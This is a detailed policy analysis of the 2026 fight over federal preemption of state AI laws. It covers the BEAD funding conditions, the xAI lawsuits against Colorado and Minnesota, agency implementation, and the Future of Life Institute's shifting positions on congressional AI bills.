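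Wisconsin was awarded $1.05 billion in BEAD money. Nationally, about 49% of the program's money will be left over. The proportion varies by state with the cost of building, but at the national rate Wisconsin would have about $520 million at risk. A Wisconsin legislator who wanted to copy SB 53 would have to justify risking that sum for a law that binds a handful of companies, most of them in California. California can better afford the risk. During the moratorium fight, the commentators Daniel Cochrane and Jack Fitzhenry wrote that small conservative states with large rural populations need BEAD money, while rich progressive ones can do without it.

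The order justifies the condition by claiming that fragmented AI regulation threatens broadband projects and the AI applications that will run on them. Bullock finds this hard to take seriously, and it is difficult to see how a safety report from an AI developer would slow cable-laying in rural Wisconsin. States would argue that Congress set the formula for dividing the money and never authorized Commerce to withhold it for unrelated reasons. They would also rely on the Constitution's Spending Clause, under which courts have required conditions on federal grants to be clear in advance, related to the program and not coercive.

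A recent case favors the states. In November 2025, a federal court in Rhode Island ruled that the Transportation Department had exceeded its statutory authority, acted arbitrarily and violated the Spending Clause by trying to make its grants conditional on help with immigration enforcement. But the BEAD statute gives Commerce protection that the Transportation Department lacked. It exempts Commerce's decisions from the Administrative Procedure Act, the usual basis for challenging an agency's action as arbitrary. In suits brought under the BEAD statute itself, courts can overturn a decision essentially only for corruption, fraud or misconduct. States might avoid that limit by arguing that Commerce acted entirely outside the statute, but courts rarely accept this argument.

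Bullock concluded that no one knew who would win. A state could go several years without the money before winning, so the threat may work even if it is illegal.

The order's other funding provision, on discretionary grants, is broader. The federal government gives state and local governments about a trillion dollars a year, more than a quarter of it through discretionary programs. Congress gave agencies wide latitude over some of those grants and very little over others, so whether the provision can lawfully be applied will differ from one grant to the next.

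### What the agencies did

Andy Jung, a lawyer at the think tank TechFreedom, reviewed the agencies' progress in a 22 June commentary for the Washington Legal Foundation (WLF, 2026). By then, only the Justice Department had met its deadline. The table also covers later developments.

| Agency | Task | Deadline | Position in early December 2026 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Justice Department | AI Litigation Task Force | 10 January | Established 9 January |
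| Commerce Department | List of onerous state laws | 11 March | No sign of publication |
| Commerce Department | Notice barring states with onerous laws from BEAD non-deployment funds | 11 March | No sign that any state has lost money over its AI laws |
| FTC | Policy statement on preemption | 11 March | Proposed version only, with no sign of a final one |
| FCC | Proceeding on a disclosure standard | 90 days after the Commerce list | No sign that the 90 days have begun |

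Jung found that Commerce still had not published its list more than three months after the 11 March 2026 deadline. Some reference sites report that Commerce published it on that day, but no Commerce document supports this, and the sites seem to have mistaken the deadline for the publication date.

The broadband notice was delayed repeatedly. On 6 March the head of the National Telecommunications and Information Administration (NTIA), the Commerce agency that runs BEAD, postponed the guidance to review comments and meet state officials, according to Broadband Breakfast's *NTIA Needs More Time to Issue Guidance on Non-Deployment Funding* (2026). Broadband Breakfast's *Lutnick Aiming for Non-Deployment Guidance 'Over the Next Two Months'* reported that in April the Commerce Secretary, Howard Lutnick, expected to have a plan "over the next two months".

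In September the NTIA said it would spend some of the leftover BEAD money on a new round of bidding and address other uses in a later update (Neenan, 2026, *Some Remaining BEAD Funds to be Used on New Bidding Round*). At the end of that month, states were still waiting to hear how they could use the rest (Keith, 2026, *Senators Press NTIA on BEAD Non-Deployment Funds*). California accepted its BEAD funding in November but disputed the White House's conditions and said it still wanted to enforce its own net neutrality rules (Neenan, 2026, *California Accepts BEAD Funding, But Disputes Trump White House Conditions*).

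The FTC published its proposal soon after Jung's review and took comments until 31 July. The FTC (2026) announced a 2–0 vote to publish and again used Colorado's act as the example of a law that federal rules would preempt. Colorado had replaced that act by then. Tech Policy Press' *The FTC Statement on AI Bias Lacks Conviction* points out that the original act required companies to take measures against discrimination but never expressly required them to "embed ideological bias", contrary to what the order alleged. EPIC (2026) opposed the proposal in its comments.

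In November the Justice Department created an AI task force separate from the AI Litigation Task Force. According to *Justice Department creates new task force to police AI misuse* (Dille, 2026), the new task force coordinates the department's criminal and civil enforcement involving AI.

### xAI v. Colorado

The administration's first court action against a state AI law began as a private lawsuit. On 9 April 2026 xAI, Elon Musk's AI company, sued Colorado's attorney general, Phil Weiser, to stop the Colorado AI Act. xAI argued that the act's rules on algorithmic discrimination would force developers to change their models' outputs to fit the state's preferred viewpoints, according to Squire Patton Boggs' *The Colorado AI Act Hits a Wall* (2026). The company based its claims on the First Amendment, the Dormant Commerce Clause, due process and equal protection.

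The Justice Department intervened on xAI's side on 24 April, arguing that Colorado's act violated equal protection, the Fourteenth Amendment's guarantee that a state will not discriminate without adequate justification. The act restricted AI systems with unlawful unequal effects on protected groups but exempted efforts to increase diversity or redress past discrimination. That exemption allowed the charge that the state itself was treating people differently by race or sex.

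The parties almost immediately asked the court to suspend the case because legislators might replace the act before it took effect, according to Bloomberg Government's *Colorado AI Bias Law Paused as Musk's xAI Seeks Injunction*. Magistrate Judge Cyrus Chung granted the request on 27 April.

The US District Court for the District of Colorado's *Minute Order* (2026) shows that Weiser agreed to hold off on enforcing the act and that Chung made the agreement binding. Chung found good cause for a pause but did not rule on whether the act was constitutional, so the federal government got a delay in Colorado but no precedent that it could use elsewhere. Accounts of the order vary. WLF published Jung's statement that the court "fully blocked enforcement", and Jung counted the case as the Task Force's first win. Others reported that Colorado had simply agreed not to enforce the act.

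The pause in Chung's order also covers any replacement law from the same legislative session, including the one Governor Polis signed on 14 May. Once Colorado adopts final rules under the new law, xAI has 28 days to ask for a preliminary injunction. Weiser may not investigate or penalize any violation that occurs before the court rules on that request or in the 14 days afterwards. The replacement is due to take effect on 1 January 2027, and unless the court has ruled by then, companies will at first be able to break it without any penalty from the state.

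It is hard to say how far the lawsuit caused the repeal. Bullock notes that Polis had disliked the original act so much that he supported federal preemption to get rid of it, and Jenner & Block's *DOJ Joins xAI in Lawsuit Challenging Colorado AI Act* describes Weiser as already skeptical. The lawsuit put pressure on officials who were looking for a way out of the act. California's leaders, who chose SB 53 and have defended it, would be much less likely to settle.

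The equal-protection argument also wouldn't apply to SB 53, because the law doesn't sort people by race or sex. Of xAI's four claims, the speech claim is the most likely to reappear in a challenge to California's law.

### The Minnesota case, and the lawsuits nobody filed

xAI also sued Minnesota, over a 2026 ban on "nudification", the use of AI to make fake nude images of real people. It asked for an emergency order before the ban took effect on 1 August, according to the US District Court for the District of Minnesota's *Order* (2026). In August the Justice Department filed a statement of interest supporting the company, as Raw Story's *Trump DOJ sides with Elon Musk in fight against nudify ban* (2026) reported. Such a statement lets the government give its views without becoming a party. The filing sits awkwardly with Sacks's promise to protect children, who are among the victims of these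 tools, though the order's exception for child safety never covered lawsuits.

No federal suit against SB 53 or the RAISE Act was publicly known by early December 2026. SB 53 had then been in force for eleven months. The RAISE Act's final terms take effect only in January 2027, so a challenge may still come.

No state or advocacy group appears to have sued over the order itself, although state attorneys general readily sued Trump over other matters. The October 2026 entries in the Progressive State Leaders Committee's *Cases*, a tracker of such litigation, include suits over propane-cylinder waste and a 250-foot arch in Washington, but none over the AI order.

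The most likely explanation is that the order had not yet hurt anyone in a way a court could fix. Federal courts hear cases only from those with an actual or imminent injury. The order tells officials to look for money they can lawfully withhold, and if they have withheld none, a state has no loss to show. The government could also answer that the order allows only what federal law allows. In the transportation case, the states sued after the department had put the immigration condition into its grant agreements, so they had something specific to challenge. A Commerce notice cutting off California would give that state the same. Until then, the delay protects the order from judicial review, and states don't know whether they are on the list.

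### State lawmaking after the order

States kept passing AI laws. New York completed the RAISE Act amendments in March 2026, Colorado replaced its AI act in May, and Minnesota adopted its nudification ban. In June, Jung concluded that states remained "in the driver's seat" and that a patchwork of state rules looked inevitable.

The number of AI laws that states passed in 2026 is poor evidence of whether the order deterred them. Public concern about AI was growing, so the total could have risen even if the order had deterred many legislators. A count also leaves out bills that sponsors never introduced, and it gives a ban on fake nude images the same weight as a safety law for frontier developers. Colorado's replacement for its AI act counts as a new law, although it left companies in the state with lighter duties than before. A better test would compare poorer rural states, which need the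 broadband money, with rich ones that don't, and would look at what the laws require.

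## FLI's position in the 2026 fights over federal AI law

On 9 February 2026, FLI launched "Protect What's Human", an advertising campaign aimed at voters, with a budget of up to $8 million, as Hardin (2026) announced in *Future of Life Institute Launches Multimillion Dollar Nationwide AI Regulation Campaign*. It began in Iowa, Kentucky, Maine, Michigan and North Carolina, with a six- or seven-figure sum for each state. North Carolina's share was $1.2 million, according to the news site Cardinal & Pine. The two advertisements, "Hands" and "Wisdom", show farmers, carpenters and parents with their children. Their message is that tools have always made people stronger without replacing them.

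The campaign called for "common-sense safety standards" from both the states and the federal government, but FLI named no bill in the announcement and did not mention preemption. Anthony Aguirre, FLI's president and chief executive, told Cardinal & Pine that he wanted outside testing of AI systems before companies deploy them, as happens with drugs, and called this the "bare minimum". The site reported that the testing would ideally be federal. FLI was probably defending state laws mostly because Congress had passed so little.

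By June 2026, several states, some led by Republicans and some by Democrats, had passed AI laws that year, including Iowa, according to Fortune's *Just months after Trump warned states not to regulate AI* (2026). No evidence shows that FLI's advertisements contributed to these laws.

### The White House's March recommendations

On 20 March the White House published its recommendations for a federal AI law. They called for broad preemption of existing state AI laws and a "light-touch" approach that relied on existing agencies, according to Latham & Watkins' *Trump Administration Takes Major Steps Toward Comprehensive Federal AI Regulation* (2026). States would still control zoning, enforce general consumer protection laws and decide how their own governments use AI, according to *How Anti-AI Propaganda Hurts the Public* (2026) by the computer scientist Andrew Ng, who supports the plan.

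Two days later Kleinman called the plan "another handout to Big Tech" and said that a framework with "federal preemption without meaningful guardrails" wasn't serious about protecting Americans. In notes published with Kleinman's statement, Jones called the December order "fairly weak" without Congress and said this was why the White House was now asking Congress to act.

That is compatible with most of Kleinman's December statement, since a weak order can still lack a democratic mandate and still be an attempt to protect companies. It does seem to retreat from the claim that the order actually shielded AI companies from accountability. That claim is harder to defend, because by 22 March the administration had not gone to court against any state AI law or published its list of onerous ones.

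Each description also suited FLI's purpose at the time. The alarming description of the order helped rally opponents in December. In March, FLI could point to the order's weakness as a reason for Congress not to pass the statute that would have made preemption effective.

Jones also accused the White House of breaking its promise not to stand in the way of state child-safety laws. Kleinman said that Sacks had "tried to block commonsense child safety legislation in conservative states like Utah". FLI offered no evidence for this charge, and neither Jones nor Kleinman named the Utah bill or said what Sacks had done to stop it.

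If Sacks did try to kill a child-safety bill in Utah, he broke the promise he made at the signing, but he did not violate the order, whose written exception for child safety is narrower than his promise. If the bill also regulated how companies build or test advanced models, however, the White House could have objected to that part and still claimed to have kept its word.

### Testing models before release

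In April Anthropic announced Mythos, a model so good at finding software vulnerabilities that the company restricted access to it. In early May the New York Times reported that the White House was considering an order on testing powerful models before release. Aguirre called the premise "enormously encouraging" in a statement published in *White House working group on AI* (Hardin, 2026). He compared such testing to the oversight of aviation, pharmaceuticals and nuclear power.

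Trump was due to sign the order on 21 May but postponed it at the last moment. Sacks, who had left his White House post in late March, had lobbied against it, as had Elon Musk and Mark Zuckerberg, according to Kahn (2026) in *Tech billionaires convinced Trump to back off an AI executive order*. The next day FLI released a poll in which 79% of Republican voters wanted the government to test AI models for safety before release, and 87% wanted it to have the power to block models that pose a national security threat.

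FLI sponsored the poll, and Kahn gives neither the number of people surveyed nor the exact questions. Oddly, more people supported blocking models than testing them. The wording may explain this, since a question about models "that pose a national security threat" presupposes that they are dangerous. Future of Life Institute's *The Pro-Human AI Declaration* (2026) gives more detail about a separate national poll, in which FLI showed 1,004 likely voters pairs of opposing statements on 19 and 20 February. Results from that format depend heavily on how attractive the sponsor makes the opposing statement.

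Even if the May figures are accurate, they tell us nothing about preemption, like the polls that Kleinman cited in 2025.

Trump signed a lighter version of the postponed order on 2 June. It asks companies to give the government early access to their models but cuts the voluntary review period from 90 days to 30, according to Semafor's *Trump signs AI order after delay* (2026). Aguirre called it "an important step in the right direction" in the Future of Life Institute's *FLI President on the White House Executive Order* (2026). But he said voluntary frameworks were not enough and asked for a mandatory review that would let the government block models posing an unacceptable national security risk.

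FLI could welcome the June order after condemning December's without contradicting itself on policy. The June order gave federal officials a way to examine dangerous models, whereas the December order attacked state safeguards without providing any federal ones. FLI was less consistent about method. Kleinman had objected in December to "executive fiat", but Aguirre now encouraged Trump to "push further in this direction". Although a voluntary program needs little from Congress, a mandatory one would need a new statute or a very broad reading of an existing one.

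Ten days later the administration tried the second route, using Commerce Department export controls to bar foreign nationals from Anthropic's newest models. Anthropic couldn't separate its users by nationality, so it disabled the models worldwide and restored widespread access only on 1 July, according to FLI's June newsletter, *What does global governance of AI look like?* In *Congress Should Do Something*, Bullock (2026) described the episode as de facto licensing under powers not designed for advanced AI, with no due process for the company, and thought it made federal legislation urgent.

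### Which preemption FLI opposes

Kleinman's phrase "without meaningful guardrails" left open whether FLI would accept preemption if Congress added strong safeguards. FLI's responses to the 2026 proposals partly answer that question.

| Proposal in 2026 | Effect on state law | FLI's known public response |
|---|---|---|
| White House recommendations, March | Broad preemption of state AI laws | Opposed |
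| Senator Blackburn's draft, March | Overrides some state laws, mainly on AI development | Praised, without mentioning preemption |
| Great American AI Act, draft, June | Overrides state laws on model development for three years | Reported other people's opposition |
| FRONTIER Act, July | Narrower preemption than the June draft | None |
| SAFE AI Act, MONITOR Act and revised FRONTIER Act, pending in December | Leave stronger state laws standing | None |

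In the notes to Aguirre's May statement, Hardin called a proposal from Blackburn "groundbreaking" and said that it had won support across the ideological spectrum. Hardin didn't name the bill, but it was almost certainly the TRUMP AMERICA AI Act, a discussion draft that Blackburn released in March. Part of the acronym stands for "Eliminating Regulatory Interstate Chaos". The draft would override at least some state AI laws and limit state regulation of AI development, while preserving some state consumer protection powers, according to Biometric Update's *Senate Republicans press national AI framework to preempt states*.

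Blackburn offered far more in return for preemption than the White House did. Her draft includes the Kids Online Safety Act, and supporters said it would strengthen federal testing of the most advanced AI systems and let individuals sue developers over harms. According to The Daily Signal, it would set a minimum for child protection, while the White House framework would set a maximum. *Blackburn Announces Growing Momentum for TRUMP AMERICA AI Act* (Office of Senator Marsha Blackburn, 2026) lists several groups that had fought preemption in 2025 as supporters, including Americans for Responsible Innovation, Encode and the Institute for Family Studies, but does not list FLI.

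So a preemption clause alone did not make FLI oppose a bill. But Hardin wrote only two sentences about the proposal and did not mention the clause, so they are weak evidence that FLI approved of the trade.

In June the White House offered Congress a different trade. It would back the Kids Online Safety Act, federal age verification and the NO FAKES Act, a bill on unauthorized digital replicas of people, in exchange for preemption of state AI laws, according to Stan (2026) in *White House offers to trade state AI preemption*. The offer is awkward for FLI because it would answer some of Kleinman's complaints about children but do little about the catastrophic risks that SB 53 addresses.

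#### The Obernolte–Trahan draft

On 4 June Representatives Jay Obernolte, a California Republican, and Lori Trahan, a Massachusetts Democrat, released the 269-page Great American AI Act as a discussion draft. Its three-year preemption would cover state laws "specifically regulating the development" of an AI model. Trahan's office said the bill would "federalize" the frontier safety laws of California, New York and Illinois, according to Roll Call's *Bipartisan AI draft proposes three-year preemption of state laws* (2026). Large developers would have to publish safety frameworks much like those California's SB 53 requires, with penalties of up to $1 million a day.

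Opponents argued that nobody can separate a model's development from its behavior. A company that must stop its model from helping to build a bioweapon will do much of that work in training, so it could claim that almost any state safety rule regulates development. A large coalition made this case in Demand Progress' *Opposition to the Great American AI Act* (2026) and added that state attorneys general might drop cases rather than spend years litigating the point. Although Americans for Responsible Innovation had supported Blackburn's draft, it ran advertisements in Massachusetts urging Trahan to oppose preemption, as MacKenzie announced.

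Bullock gave more weight to the case for federal regulation. States lack the staff and legal powers to supervise AI companies closely. xAI, for example, complies with SB 53 by publishing a framework that describes its safety practices only in general terms, and California has no realistic way to demand more. The draft would let the Commerce Department set minimum standards for these frameworks and license the outside auditors who check companies' work. Bullock would have accepted the loss of the three state safety laws in return for stronger federal versions. But courts would probably read the clause as covering more than those three laws, so Bullock judged the draft harmful on balance as written.

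FLI did not sign the coalition's letter. In its June newsletter, FLI reported that more than 200 state legislators from both parties had urged Congress to drop the three-year ban, but FLI did not give its own view. It may have sympathized with the legislators, but it had been much blunter about the White House plan in March.

Seven weeks after releasing the draft, Obernolte and Trahan introduced a revised bill, the FRONTIER Act, with narrower preemption and stronger auditing. Bullock called it "by far the best AI safety bill ever introduced", and Encode's general counsel considered it meaningfully better than the draft, according to *What They're Saying*, from Trahan's office. The AI Verification and Evaluation Research Institute also praised it but wanted state laws to stay in force until their federal replacements were ready. FLI is not among the supporters quoted.

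#### The September letter

FLI stated its position most clearly on 16 September, when it signed a letter to Senate leaders published by Americans for Responsible Innovation (2026). The signatories wanted a "strong floor" of federal rules and asked Congress to preserve states' right to add stricter ones. They also wanted binding government safety standards for advanced AI and independent audits of the models. They called these demands the minimum for any federal framework.

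Under a federal floor, states can set stricter rules than Congress but not weaker ones. FLI therefore opposes a ceiling that stops states from doing more, but it does not oppose a national standard or every displacement of state law. This position is firmer than Kleinman's in March, which could have allowed a ceiling if the federal safeguards were good enough. Taken literally, it would also conflict with any part of Blackburn's draft that stops states from regulating development more strictly. FLI may have hardened its view over the summer, or accepted a shared text that went further than its own position.

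Eleven AI bills cleared committee in Congress over the summer, but none had reached the House floor by 17 September, according to *11 AI Bills Cleared Committee this Summer* (Saxena, 2026).

By early December Congress had passed none of the leading proposals, but they had come much closer to FLI's terms. The SAFE AI Act, Senator Adam Schiff's MONITOR Act and Trahan's revised FRONTIER Act would each create a regulator in the Commerce Department with power to block dangerous models. None would preempt stronger state laws, and *The strongest AI bills yet* (Hashim, Irwin and Ford, 2026) called this a remarkable political shift. The MONITOR Act comes closest to what Aguirre asked for in June, because it would require developers to get approval before releasing an advanced model. The revised FRONTIER Act sets no binding safety standards, so it falls short of what the September letter called for.

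### The critics and the midterms

Supporters of a federal standard objected to both the goals and the campaign methods of groups like FLI. Ng, who has founded several AI companies, complained in March about organizations that survey the public to find "whatever messages will turn people against AI". He cited a British group's research, which found that warnings of human extinction had largely failed to persuade people, while warnings about job losses and harm to children moved them to act. Ng did not name FLI, but his description fits much of its advertising.

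FLI was open about its larger fears, though. Aguirre told Cardinal & Pine that AI posed risks to "the human race as a whole". An argument that tests well can also be true. The more damaging criticism is that a parent alarmed by chatbots would still need a different argument to care about SB 53.

Ng also argued that one state's bad law could hold back AI development across the country. *Congress Should Divide and Conquer on AI, Deepfakes, and Children's Safety* (2026), from the Information Technology and Innovation Foundation, a think tank, supported preemption to prevent fragmented regulation. But it opposed tying preemption to the online safety bills, because combining them could sabotage the debate on each issue. Jones was therefore wrong to write that "no one thinks preemption is a good idea except Big Tech". However, Ng's argument, like the December order, includes no federal safety rules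 to replace the state ones.

In *The pro-human movement is winning*, a statement issued on 5 November, two days after the midterm elections, Kleinman (2026) said that voters in "ruby red and navy blue states" had embraced candidates who ran on regulating AI and rebuked those who took Silicon Valley's money. He named no candidates or races, and people vote for many reasons, so his statement is poor evidence that AI decided any result. He said voters wanted "strong and effective guardrails", but did not say whether Congress or the states should write them.
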